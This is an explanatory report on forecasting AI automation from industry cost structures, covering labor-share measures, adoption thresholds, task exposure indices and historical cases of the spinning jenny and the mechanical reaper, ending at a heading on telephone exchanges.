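# Using industry cost structures to forecast where AI automation lands first

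## What is forecast, and how industries' costs are measured

Automation means handing work from people to machines or software. Economists who study it have turned much of their attention to artificial intelligence since late 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text of their own) reached the public. They often ask which industries will hand work to AI first. Some forecasters start with how each industry spends its money. An industry that spends most of its money on staff stands to save more from automation than one that spends it on steel or fuel, so industry accounts might help predict where automation will come early. These accounts are also practical to use because governments have published them for decades, while estimates of what AI can do go out of date within months.

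Whether industry cost accounts are good enough to forecast AI automation depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The claim that AI will "reach" insurance by some date could mean that insurers will use it, that they will use it in place of staff, or that jobs or profits in insurance will fall.

### Use, replacement and disruption

Adoption is the use of a technology in production by a firm or a worker, and it implies nothing about jobs. Estimates of adoption depend on what is counted. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen 2026), compares three surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms had adopted AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) at work, and about 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because the largest firms adopt most and employ most workers.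 About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, yet they employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Estimates also depend on how often people must use AI to be counted, since only 12% of workers used generative AI daily.

The wording of survey questions also affects measured AI adoption. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Reported adoption rose by 7.5 percentage points (159%) in manufacturing and by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services. Allen's figures imply that the adoption rate in professional services was nearly five times the manufacturing rate under the old question and less than three times under the new one.

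Only some AI use replaces labor. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, distinguish augmentation, where AI makes work more efficient without replacing human labor, from automation, where it replaces that labor directly. A lawyer who has a chatbot check a contract is using AI for augmentation, while a shop that lets software answer its customers' e-mails is using it for automation. The distinction applies to tasks, and a worker who loses one task usually has others to do, so AI can automate some tasks before anyone loses a job.

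Disruption is a marked fall in an industry's employment, wages, prices or profits that the technology caused. It can happen without replacement. If every law firm drafts contracts in half the time, competition may push fees down even though no lawyer is replaced. Replacement can also happen without disruption, when lower prices bring in enough new customers. The hard part is establishing that the technology caused the fall. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of telephone operators will fall by nearly 28% by 2035, but the technology news site TechInformed reported that the bureau attributes this to automated phone systems, which are much older than chatbots.

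### Labor's share of what?

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, describes each industry with a few standard quantities. For most industries, gross output is revenue from sales. Intermediate inputs are the goods and services that an industry buys and uses up. In the BEA's example of a kayak maker, these include fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. Value added is gross output minus intermediate inputs. It consists of employees' pay, taxes on production, and gross operating surplus, which includes profit.

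Forecasters calculate labor's share by dividing spending on employees, W, by either revenue, R, or value added, which is revenue minus purchases, R − M. For example, a retailer with revenue of 100 that pays 75 for the goods it sells and 12 in wages has a labor share of 12% of revenue but 48% of value added, since its value added is only 25. A law firm with the same revenue, purchases of 20 and wages of 50 has shares of 50% and 62.5%. The law firm is therefore more than four times as labor-heavy as the retailer when measured by revenue, but only 1.3 times when measured by value added.

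Once a third industry is included, the order can change depending on whether employees' pay is measured against revenue or value added. In US farming, forestry, fishing and hunting in 2025, employees received 12.1% of gross output and purchases accounted for 60.7%, according to the BEA figures in DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*. Employees' share in farming is therefore slightly larger than at the retailer when measured against revenue, but much smaller when measured against value added.

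| Per 100 of revenue | Purchases | Wages | Value added | Wages ÷ (wages + purchases) | Wages ÷ revenue | Wages ÷ value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer (invented) | 75 | 12 | 25 | 14% | 12% | 48% |
| Law firm (invented) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 71% | 50% | 62.5% |
| Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting, 2025 | 60.7 | 12.1 | 39.3 | 17% | 12.1% | 31% |

Labor's share of costs divides W by total costs. These include the cost of capital, which no firm pays as a single bill. After goods and wages, the retailer has 13 left and the law firm 30, which covers taxes, wear on buildings and equipment, and profit. Measures differ on how much of this remainder they count as a cost. The fourth column of the table leaves capital out. For industries, the BLS sets its cost shares so that labor, capital, energy, materials and services add up to the whole value of output, as described in the handbook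 chapter *Office of Productivity and Technology*. This makes labor's share of costs equal to its share of revenue. *Estimating the U.S. labor share*, by BLS staff, describes another bureau series, for the private business sector as a whole, that divides by labor and capital costs only, and the result is close to a share of value added. A forecaster who quotes "labor's share of costs" without naming the costs could mean any of these.

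Law and retail are closer together in real accounts than in the invented firms. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* series shows that legal services paid employees $189.1 billion in 2024. That is 49% of the $387.7 billion in value added shown in the bureau's *Gross Domestic Product* series for the industry. Retail paid $846.1 billion, which is between 46% and 47% of the annual rate of $1.82 trillion that the bureau's *Value Added by Industry* gave for the first half of 2024. The next revision could erase a gap this small. The September 2026 update of the retail series puts value added in the second quarter of 2025 at only $1.80 trillion, which suggests that the bureau has since lowered its 2024 figure and that retail's true share is a little higher.

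The legal figure is low partly because BEA counts proprietors' income as gross operating surplus, so pay excludes what law firm partners and family farmers earn. For its economy-wide measure, the BLS adds owners' labor back by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees do. BLS staff note that in 17 quarters between 1981 and 1987, this assumption gave owners more labor pay than their total income. An industry's labor costs also leave out the work it outsources. When a bank hires a call center company, it records the fee under purchased services, so its labor share falls even though the same calls still need answering.

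Mixing BEA and BLS tables can make retailers look more than twice as labor-heavy as they are, because the two agencies define retail output differently. BEA defines gross output for retailers and wholesalers as sales minus the cost of the goods sold, while the BLS's *Sectoral Output for Retail Trade* counts sales in full. Retail's gross output ran at about $2.9 trillion a year in late 2024, according to BEA's *Gross Output by Industry*, and pay came to roughly 29% of it. General merchandise stores, which include department stores and warehouse clubs, show how much lower the share can be when measured against sales. They paid wages of $103.9 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Wage and salary accruals*, which was 11.5% of the $906.5 billion in output that BLS reports, before counting benefits.

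Wages as a share of revenue are probably the better guide to where firms will replace labor, because the share translates directly into money saved. If software cut the wage bill by a quarter and cost nothing, the retailer would gain 3 on every 100 of sales and the law firm 12.5, though a gain of 3 would still double the profit of a retailer that had been earning 3. The share doesn't show how large an industry is, which matters to a company deciding what software to build. Retail's total wage bill is about four and a half times that of legal services. Many forecasters therefore use the exposed wage bill, the part of spending on employees that pays for tasks AI could perform or speed up.

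### Capital intensity and task exposure

Capital intensity is the amount of capital an industry uses relative to its revenue or its number of workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both tangible capital (equipment, structures, inventories, land) and intangible capital (research and development, software, artistic originals), but not financial assets. A capital intensity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of capital it covers, because a trucking company that owns many vehicles and a software publisher that owns a lot of code can both be capital-intensive.

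To make capital comparable with wages, the bureau estimates what the capital would cost to rent. In the simplest form, the rental price for a year is the price of the asset times the sum of the depreciation rate and the required rate of return. A machine that costs $100,000, loses 15% of its value a year and must earn a 10% return therefore costs $25,000 a year, even if its owner paid cash. Counting whatever remains after wages and purchases as capital income would make the law firm, with 30 left over, look more capital-intensive than the retailer, with 13, though much of the 30 may be the partners' pay for their own work.

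A task exposure index is a score for how much of an occupation's or industry's work a technology could perform or speed up. Its makers usually rate each task separately, then average the ratings across the job.

In August 2026, the BLS published an official classification of occupations by AI exposure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). It has four levels, with 206 occupations at the highest, according to TechInformed. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in that top group, yet the bureau projects 5% fewer customer service representatives by 2035 and nearly 4% more web developers. It warns that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and do not forecast adoption or job loss. Of the five outside sources that the bureau combined, three compare AI's abilities with the content of jobs, but two record what people already do with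 Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. This is a problem for using the categories as a predictor, because a ranking built on observed use will tend to agree with surveys of use, and some of that agreement is circular. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns use "exposure" to mean a task's share of queries to Claude, which is closer to adoption.

### From tasks to industry rankings

Three official US sources connect these scores to an industry's accounts. O*NET, a federal database of what workers in each occupation do, supplies the tasks, with ratings for how important, relevant and frequent each one is. According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the August 2026 release brought the number of occupations with data from workers or occupational experts to 912. Only 205 occupations got updated task ratings in that release, so many of the other ratings describe jobs as they were some years ago. The BLS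 supplies the number of people in each occupation in each industry. Its projections cover about 800 occupations across about 300 industries, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*. The national industry accounts supply pay, purchases and output, and BLS productivity tables add the value of production and labor compensation for more narrowly defined industries.

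To calculate an industry's exposed wage bill, forecasters multiply the number of workers in each occupation by their average pay and by the occupation's exposure score, then add up the results. Dividing the total by the industry's revenue gives a figure they can use to rank industries. The method's weakness is that it gives an occupation the same score in every industry, so an accountant at a hospital scores the same as one at a mining company, even if their work is very different.

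A cost-structure model ranks industries by how much they could save by automating, given their labor, capital and machine costs. A capability-based model ranks occupations or industries by how soon AI systems can do their tasks well enough, regardless of payroll. A combined model predicts automation only where AI can do the task and using it costs less than the worker.

All of them rank the industries, and the usual check on a ranking is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares each industry's predicted place with its actual place. If d is the difference between the two places and n is the number of industries, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). The result is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if a forecaster ranks five industries 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their actual places are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences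 add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A random guess would do at least this well one time in fifteen, because eight of the 120 possible orders of five industries score 0.8 or higher. Many published comparisons cover a dozen or two broad sectors, where a high correlation is less likely to arise by chance but still can.

R-squared uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. It is the share of the variation in the outcome across industries that the predictor explains. It is calculated as 1 minus the sum of squared errors left over after fitting a line, divided by the sum of squared deviations from the average. With a single predictor, it equals the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains only 25% of the variation. R-squared has no sign, so it could be just as high if labor share predicted the order of adoption backwards as if it predicted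 it correctly. One extreme industry can also account for most of the R-squared. Ranks are less sensitive to outliers, but they treat the small gap between law and retail on value added the same as any other gap between neighboring ranks.

A back-test applies these checks to events that have already happened, such as the spread of industrial robots. The cost figures have to date from before the technology arrived, because automation can lower labor's share of costs. A warehouse that replaced most of its staff with robots ten years ago has a small wage bill today, and a forecaster using today's accounts would conclude that businesses adopt robots where labor costs are low.

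## When it pays to replace labor with a machine

Industry accounts can help forecast automation only if firms respond to costs fairly consistently. Economists usually assume that a firm automates work when a machine costs less than the labor it saves. Labor's share of costs matters less in that comparison than one might expect.

### The adoption condition

A firm deciding whether to automate a task can compare a year's savings with a year's costs. Automation pays if

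share of hours saved × hourly wage × task hours per year > running cost + checking cost + (interest rate + depreciation rate) × up-front cost

The left side is the money the firm no longer spends on labor. The wage should include benefits and payroll taxes. Task hours are the total hours the firm's staff spend on the task, so they grow with the firm. Saved hours count only if the firm can cut them from its payroll or use them for other paying work. A tool that saves each of ten clerks 20 minutes a day saves no money if the clerks spend that time on longer breaks.

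On the right side, running cost includes electricity, repairs and computing. Up-front cost includes the system itself, the work of connecting it to the firm's records, and staff training. Multiplying the up-front cost by the interest rate plus the depreciation rate turns it into a yearly charge, the same way the Bureau of Labor Statistics works out what capital would cost to rent.

The time staff spend reviewing a machine's output and dealing with its failures can determine whether it pays to replace labor with AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a worker who prompts an AI system, checks the output and tries again until the result is acceptable. If each attempt takes the worker time t and succeeds with probability q, the expected time is t/q. In one of the paper's examples, a step takes 6 units of time by hand and 3.5 to prompt and check, but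 AI gets it right just 30% of the time. The worker would spend 11.7 units on average using AI, nearly twice as long as by hand.

Suppose a firm pays $30 an hour for a task that takes 2,000 hours a year, about one full-time job. A $100,000 system would halve the time, saving $30,000 a year. Interest at 10% and depreciation at 20% would come to $30,000 a year, and running the system would cost another $5,000. The firm would pay $35,000 a year to save $30,000, even if no one had to check the system's output, so it would wait to buy the system.

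The adoption threshold is where the two sides are equal. This firm would reach it if the wage rose to $35 an hour, if the task grew to 2,333 hours a year, or if the system's price fell to about $83,000. A firm twice the size, with the same wage and labor share, has 4,000 task hours and saves $60,000. It adopts the system if one system can handle the larger volume at the same running cost.

### Subscriptions

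Many firms pay for AI by subscription instead of buying a system. If a supplier charges $3 for every hour the task used to take, running costs included, the smaller firm pays $6,000 a year and the larger one pays $12,000.

| | Smaller firm buys | Larger firm buys | Smaller firm subscribes | Larger firm subscribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task hours per year | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Saving on wages | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
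| Yearly cost before checking | $35,000 | $35,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Lowest hourly wage at which it pays | $35 | $17.50 | $6 | $6 |

Both firms now adopt, and the lowest wage at which automation pays is the same for both. Task hours appear on both sides of the condition and cancel out, so adoption depends only on how the price of automation per hour of work compares with the wage saved per hour. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) reports a similar result for individual workers. In its model, the only thing a worker gives up to use AI is the time spent supervising it, and the worker's total available time does not affect whether they adopt it.

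Checking raises the threshold without bringing firm size back in. If staff spend one hour checking for every ten hours the task used to take, the net time saved falls from 50% to 40% and the lowest wage rises from $6 to $7.50. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), a unit of work goes to AI when

p × k/γ + w × v ≤ w

where w is the wage for one hour of human work, v is the hours of review and correction that replace it, p is the price of computing, k is the amount of computing the task needs (retries included) and γ is the efficiency of the AI system. Rearranged, AI takes every task for which k is at most γ(1 − v)w/p. Halving the price of computing therefore doubles the amount of computing a task can need and still be worth automating. If review takes as long as the work itself, v is 1 and no positive price is low enough.

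Firm size matters again if a subscription comes with set-up costs, because, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes, the savings over time must also cover that investment. Suppose each of the two firms must spend $70,000 to connect the software to its records, which at 30% comes to $21,000 a year. Once the subscription and an hour of checking for every ten hours of work are added, the smaller firm pays $33,000 a year to save $30,000, while the larger one pays $45,000 to save $60,000. A flat fee for unlimited use also favors large firms, because they spread it over more work. So the move from machines to subscriptions weakens the advantage of large firms most where the software needs little set-up.

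### What labor's share adds

Labor's share does not appear in the adoption condition. It comes in when the firm asks how much automation would lower its total costs.

Take a firm whose costs add up to C. Its wage bill is labor's share × C, and its exposed wage bill is labor's share × exposed part × C. If automation saves a certain fraction of each exposed dollar after all its own costs, dividing the total saving by C gives

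fall in unit cost = labor's share of costs × exposed part of the wage bill × net saving per exposed dollar

If the labor share is 40%, a quarter of the wage bill is exposed, and the net saving is 30 cents for each dollar of exposed wages, unit cost falls by 3%. It falls by 1.1% if the labor share is 15% and the other figures are unchanged. The formula holds output, wages and other input prices fixed, so it describes the first effect on a firm's costs, before customers or competitors react.

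Automation pays when its net saving is positive. The smaller firm that considered buying the system spends $60,000 in wages on the task and would lose $5,000 by automating it, a net saving of about −8% of wages. The larger firm spends $120,000 and would gain $25,000, or about 21%. These percentages depend on the wage, the hours and the cost of the system. Labor's share affects only how much they matter to the firm as a whole.

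An oil refinery with a labor share of 5% and 4,000 hours of invoice processing would therefore buy the $100,000 system, while a small law practice with a labor share of 60% and 2,000 hours of the same work would not. Ranking them by labor share would wrongly put the law practice first. Still, a $25,000 saving is trivial to a refinery, and its managers may never look into it, since doing so takes attention that no account records. Labor share may therefore predict where managers will look for savings better than it predicts where savings exist.

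Labor's share can also affect whether to automate if the up-front cost depends on the size of the whole firm rather than the size of the task. For example, a company may have to replace its record-keeping everywhere before it can automate one department. If this adds a yearly charge of 1% of total costs, the firm with a 40% labor share still gains 2%, and the firm with a 15% share roughly breaks even. A firm with a 10% share would lose money, because the automation would save only 0.75%.

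### Wages, machine costs and labor's share in theory

Zeira (1998) derived the core of the adoption condition in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*. The paper studied inventions that reduce the labor needed for production but require more capital, and concluded that only countries with high productivity adopt them, because wages there are higher. A machine that costs $10,000 a year to own saves money if it replaces a worker who earns $30,000, but not if the worker earns $6,000. Adoption then makes rich countries even more productive, which widens their lead over poor ones.

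Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, give a simple version of the adoption condition that leaves out running and checking costs. Producing one unit of a good takes either one unit of labor, at wage w, or a machine that costs k. Producers choose the machine only if R × k ≤ w, where R is the interest rate plus the depreciation rate. In this kind of model, automation can also lead to more automation. The remaining workers have more capital to work with, which raises their productivity and wages, and higher wages make the next machine worth buying.

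In Aghion, Jones and Jones's simple version of Zeira's model, output is the product of many tasks, each raised to the power of its weight, and the weights add up to 1. People do the tasks that firms have not automated, and capital does the rest. In competitive markets, each task's share of spending equals its weight, so labor's share of income is the combined weight of the tasks that people still do. If those weights add up to 0.6, labor receives 60% of income. Labor's share therefore reflects past automation but doesn't show why people still do the remaining tasks. A high share could mean that suitable machines exist but cost too much, in which case a fall in price would bring rapid automation, or that nobody has invented them.

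*The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016) allows either technology or cost to limit automation. It orders tasks from simplest to most complex and assumes that workers' advantage over machines grows with complexity. Machines can technically do every task up to some level of complexity, but a machine is cheaper only where its cost for the task is below the wage divided by the worker's productivity at that task. Firms automate up to whichever limit comes first. Cheaper machines therefore change which tasks firms automate only if the cost limit comes first, and more capable machines do so only if the technical limit comes first. Capability-based models of AI automation in effect assume that the technical limit comes first, cost-structure models assume that the cost limit does, and combined models check both.

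Both limits move over time. In the full version of their model, where companies also decide what to invent, automation makes it cheaper to produce with labor, which discourages companies from developing more automation. A forecast that uses today's wages may therefore do reasonably well over a few years but badly over several decades. The neat ordering of tasks also fits AI poorly because, as Demirer and colleagues point out, AI's abilities can differ sharply even between neighboring steps of the same work.

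### Comparative advantage

Dividing the wage by productivity matters because a highly paid worker may also get a lot done. Suppose an insurer employs one claims handler who costs $60 an hour and settles 10 claims in that time, and another who costs $20 an hour and settles 5. Each claim costs $6 with the faster handler, $4 with the slower one, and $5 with a machine that costs $40 an hour and settles 8. The insurer saves money by replacing only the faster handler, even though that handler settles more claims an hour than the machine.

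A machine has an absolute advantage over a worker if it does more in the same time, and a comparative advantage, in the sense used here, if it does more for the same money. *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. It treats task exposure indices as measures of absolute advantage, and argues that adoption depends on AI's productivity relative to its cost of use and the worker's productivity relative to the wage. Industry accounts record wages but not how productive particular workers are at particular tasks, so a high average wage is an uncertain sign that automation will pay.

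A tool can also outperform a worker at something that the job hardly needs. Koren and colleagues value each type of output by how much an additional unit would help in that job. A worker adopts AI when an hour of supervising it produces more value than an hour of working without it. An accountant may have no reason to use software that writes advertising copy, even if it writes far faster than the accountant can. In their model, absolute advantage is therefore necessary but not sufficient for adoption. They also find that once a tool passes the threshold for adoption, small further improvements greatly widen its range of worthwhile uses. If so, adoption could rise abruptly even though AI improves steadily, and forecasters who extend a slow early trend would predict the rise too late.

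### Waiting for cheaper machines

So far the firm has chosen between automating now and never automating. It can also wait until next year, which may be the best choice if prices are falling quickly, even when automation already pays.

The larger firm from the earlier example saves $60,000 a year with the $100,000 system. Suppose the price of new systems falls by 40% a year. After a year, a new system costs $60,000, so the firm's own system, with 20% of its capacity worn out, is worth only $48,000. The firm has lost $52,000 in value and spent $10,000 on interest and $5,000 on running costs. The total is $67,000, more than it saved, so it does better to keep paying wages for a year. If it then buys at $60,000, the same calculation gives a cost of $42,200 for the following year, and automation pays.

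The depreciation rate in the adoption condition therefore has to include the expected fall in price as well as wear. This raises the threshold most for the technologies improving fastest, so rapid progress can delay purchases in the short run. A subscriber has much less reason to wait, since next year's price cut will apply to next year's bill. It can still lose its spending on set-up and training if a later system would need less of either. The calculation also leaves out the risk that a firm that waits may lose customers to a rival that has already cut its prices.

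### Tasks that depend on one another

The adoption condition treats each task separately, which suits a call center, where one badly handled call doesn't harm the next. In other work, one failure can ruin the whole result. The economist Michael Kremer described this in a 1993 model named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor's point that, in this model, making one step more reliable raises the value of improving all the others.

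*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. For example, suppose a worker has nine hours for three tasks, the quality of each equals the hours spent on it, and the product's value in dollars is the three qualities multiplied together. Spending three hours on each task makes the product worth 3 × 3 × 3, or $27. If a machine does one task at a quality of only 2, compared with the worker's 3, the worker can spend 4.5 hours on each of the others, and the product's value rises to 2 × 4.5 × 4.5, or $40.50.

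When tasks depend on each other, automating several together can also be profitable even if automating any one alone would lose money. In the same example, suppose machines have a quality of 4 and cost $56 each. One machine raises the product's value to $81, a gain of $54, which does not cover its cost. Two machines raise the value to 4 × 4 × 9, or $144, a gain of $117 for $112. The firm therefore buys two machines, although a forecaster who evaluated each one separately would predict no automation.

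Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, task exposure indices overstate how much labor machines will displace, because the indices simply add up the risk to each task. The tasks that remain can become more valuable, and workers' income can rise. This result does not extend to workers whose tasks are easy to separate, and industry accounts do not distinguish between the two kinds of work.

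The order of tasks also matters. Demirer and colleagues study work made up of steps in a fixed sequence, where AI can do several steps in a row and a person checks only the last. In one example, the three steps take 25, 6 and 8 units of time by hand, and AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If each step is considered separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, and the whole sequence takes 35.4 units of the worker's time. If AI does all three, each attempt takes the worker 4 units to prompt and check. About 26% of attempts succeed, so the expected total is 15.6 units. AI does the second step even though a person would do it better and in less time, because handing that step back to a person would add to the total human work.

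This assumes that checking the end result takes no longer when AI has also done the earlier steps. That is doubtful for, for example, a report based on an analysis nobody has looked at. Demirer and colleagues reply that longer chains would still save time if the extra checking for each added step took less time than handling that step separately.

Work with the same exposure to AI can gain different amounts from it, depending on the order of the steps. Suppose AI does two steps fairly well and two badly, and that by hand the first two take 8 units each and the others take 6 each. If the two kinds alternate, AI saves nothing and the work takes 28 units. If the two steps that AI does fairly well are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24.

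To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of AI exposure with records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from business processes documented by practitioners and from a language model that put O\*NET tasks in sequence. AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the neighboring ones, even when the researchers compared similar steps in different workflows. Where exposed steps were more scattered, AI did a smaller share of the work. The pattern fits the model, although neighboring steps may also resemble each other in ways that the exposure ratings miss, and the practitioners' documents cover only business processes. If the explanation is right, the exposed wage bill is flawed because it gives a dollar of exposed wages the same weight whether the exposed steps are scattered or side by side. Better exposure scores for individual tasks would not fix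 this.

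## Labor costs as a predictor in past waves of automation

The adoption condition implies that firms should adopt machines sooner where labor is expensive or hard to find. Many forecasters also assume that the industries or plants that spend the largest share of their budgets on labor automate first. These claims need separate tests, because an industry can have a large labor share while paying its workers very little. Hand spinning in the eighteenth century was one, and economic historians still disagree about whether wages caused it to mechanize.

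### The spinning jenny

James Hargreaves, a weaver in Lancashire, invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s. It let one woman spin cotton on a dozen spindles at once, and soon on 24, instead of the single spindle of a spinning wheel. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, nearly all in factories that received state aid. The French knew about the machine. John Holker, the government's inspector of foreign manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get one in 1771, and officials tried to popularize it. France also had a large cotton industry, which imported 11 million pounds of raw cotton in 1786 to Britain's 18 million. Britain had about 14 times as many jennies per pound of imported cotton.

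The economic historian Robert Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, attributes the difference to the price of labor relative to machines. A jenny for home use cost about 840 pence in England and 2,800 sous in France, while a spinner earned 6.25 pence a day in England and 9 sous in France. The machine therefore cost an English spinner 134 days' wages and a French spinner 311. To find out whether it was worth buying, Allen solved this equation for r, the yearly rate of return:

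J = Σ (w × ΔL − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t, summed over the years t = 1 to n

J is the price of the jenny, w the daily wage, ΔL the days of labor saved each year, m the yearly cost of maintenance, and n the number of years the jenny lasts. ΔL equals Y × D × (1 − 1/P), where Y is the number of working days in a year, D is the fraction of each day spent spinning, and P is the ratio of hourly output with a jenny to hourly output with a wheel.

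In Allen's central case, a woman spins for 40% of the day on 250 days a year, or 100 full days. A spinning jenny triples her output per hour, lasts ten years and costs a tenth of its price to maintain each year. It saves her 67 days a year if she spins the same amount of yarn as before. In England those days are worth 417 pence, or 333 after maintenance, and the return is 38%. In France they are worth 600 sous, or 320 after maintenance, but the machine costs 2,800 sous, so the return is only 2.5%. Other investments paid about 15%. Allen also tried other values for the hours worked and the gain in productivity. The English return beat 15% in eight of nine cases, while the French return barely beat it in one.

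Some of the inputs are rough. Allen found prices only for large workshop jennies and assumed that a small one cost half as much. The maintenance cost comes from a hand-operated spinning machine that Indian planners promoted in the 1950s. Allen's calculated return of −5.2% for eighteenth-century India is based on estimates of both the price of a jenny and women's wages there.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, object that Allen's spinner buys an expensive machine and uses it for only 33 days a year. They assume instead that she keeps working 100 days a year and sells three times as much yarn. With Allen's other inputs unchanged, the return rises to 139% in England and 53.5% in France, so the jenny should have been profitable in both countries.

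The table applies both assumptions to the cost of spinning 100 pounds of cotton, excluding the cotton itself. It uses Allen's prices and wages, and assumes that a woman spins a pound a day on a wheel and that the equipment must earn 15% a year.

| | Wheel, 100 days a year | Jenny, 33 days a year | Jenny, 100 days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: cost per 100 pounds | 629 pence | 460 pence | 292 pence |
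| France: cost per 100 pounds | 907 sous | 1,138 sous | 579 sous |
| England: labor's share of that cost | 99% | 45% | 71% |
| France: labor's share of that cost | 99% | 26% | 52% |

The jenny is more profitable in England than in France under either assumption, so wages and prices are enough to rank the two countries correctly. But the two assumptions give opposite answers about whether French spinners would buy jennies at all. The calculation with 100 days of work also assumes that spinners can sell three times as much yarn without lowering its price, which would not have stayed true for long if they had all bought jennies.

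In *The Spinning Jenny* (2011), a reply to his critics, Allen points out that profitability remains much higher in England even on their assumption. He also argues that spinners probably worked only as much as they needed to reach a target level of consumption. In *Losing the Thread*, Humphries and Schneider find this hard to reconcile with the evidence that many spinners were poor and short of work.

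Humphries and Schneider also dispute that English spinners earned high wages. They collected more than 4,000 observations of spinners' daily wages from account books and from the social commentators Allen relied on. For the same fiber and type of worker, wages in the account books were about 37% lower than the commentators claimed. Merchants paid spinners by the pound of yarn, and Humphries and Schneider found no rise in these piece rates in the years before Hargreaves invented the jenny in the 1760s. If the cost of spinning wasn't rising, it is hard to see how it could have prompted the invention.

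Allen answers in *Spinning their wheels* that the new data do not show how many hours the women worked, so their hourly wages could still have been high. Humphries and Schneider respond that a merchant who pays by the pound does not care whether a pound of yarn takes one day or two to spin. This is a good answer if the merchant decides whether to finance a machine, but in Allen's calculation the spinner buys the machine, and she does care how long the work takes.

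The new wage records cover only Britain, and French spinners may have cost even less to employ. The records therefore count more against the claim that rising wages explain when the jenny appeared than against the claim that relative costs explain where it spread. The comparison between countries is still fairly weak evidence, because it relies on one reported wage for each country and on prices for a different size of machine.

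### Reapers and the size of farms

Cyrus McCormick and Obed Hussey patented mechanical reapers, horse-drawn machines that cut grain, in the early 1830s. American farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s, as Rhodes (2016) recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*. The economist Paul David (1966), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in the Ante-Bellum Midwest*, explained the delay with an adoption threshold measured in acres:

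smallest acreage at which a reaper pays = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ wages saved per acre

Suppose a reaper costs $30 a year and saves 75 cents in wages on each acre. It pays on farms with more than 40 acres of grain. If wages rise by a third, it saves $1 an acre and pays on farms with more than 30.

David estimated that around 1850 a farm needed about 46 acres of grain to justify buying a reaper, when the average farm had about 25. By the mid-1850s this threshold had fallen to about 35 acres and the average had risen to about 30. In his account, the fall in the threshold did more to spread reapers than the growth of farms did. He attributed the fall to railroad building, which had increased the demand for workers in the Midwest and so raised wages relative to the price of reapers.

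The economist Alan Olmstead challenged both David's numbers and his model. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), he calculated that correcting just two of David's inputs raises the threshold by about 93%. A threshold of 35 acres would become nearly 68, more than twice the average farm's grain acreage, yet reaper sales were already booming. A forecaster using the corrected threshold would have predicted the boom much too late.

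Farmers often shared reapers, contrary to the model's further assumption that each farmer buys one for a single farm. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found surprisingly many small farmers in records of early buyers. These farmers could buy reapers because of local markets for reaping services and exchanges between neighbors. Farmers could also hire a reaper by the acre, much as a firm subscribes to software, and so did not need a large farm to profit from using one. Sharing therefore undermines David's farm-size threshold, but wages could still affect adoption.

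Olmstead also criticized David for assuming that the reaper barely improved between 1833 and the 1870s. McCormick sold two reapers in 1840 and later admitted they weren't very useful. In 1859 the McCormick brothers made and sold more than 5,000. Farmers in 1840 may have refused to buy reapers because the machines worked badly, in which case even much higher wages might not have persuaded them.

In *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70* (1974), Richard Pomfret tried to separate these causes in Ontario, where reapers spread in the 1860s, about a decade later than in the United States. He compared David's threshold with the whole range of farm sizes instead of the average, which let him predict the number of reapers. His predictions followed actual adoption. He then recalculated the number with particular changes left out. Improvements in the machine mattered most, followed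 by growth in the amount of grain per farm, and changes in the price of labor relative to machines mattered least. One improvement was a self-raking reaper, which needed one operator instead of two.

Pomfret's method also shows why the same rise in wages can have a small effect on adoption in one decade and a large one in the next. In a hypothetical group of 100 farms, ten have more than 45 acres of grain, 15 have between 35 and 45, and 45 have between 25 and 35. If a rise in wages lowers the threshold for adoption from 45 acres to 35, another 15 farms adopt. If a second rise of the same size lowers it to 25, 45 more do. The average farm size, or the average wage in an industry, doesn't show where most potential adopters fall relative to the threshold.

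Pomfret looked for evidence that Ontario farmers shared reapers and found none, but he concedes in the thesis that the case against sharing is "far from proven". If farmers did share, the model would have predicted too few reapers.

### Telephone exchanges

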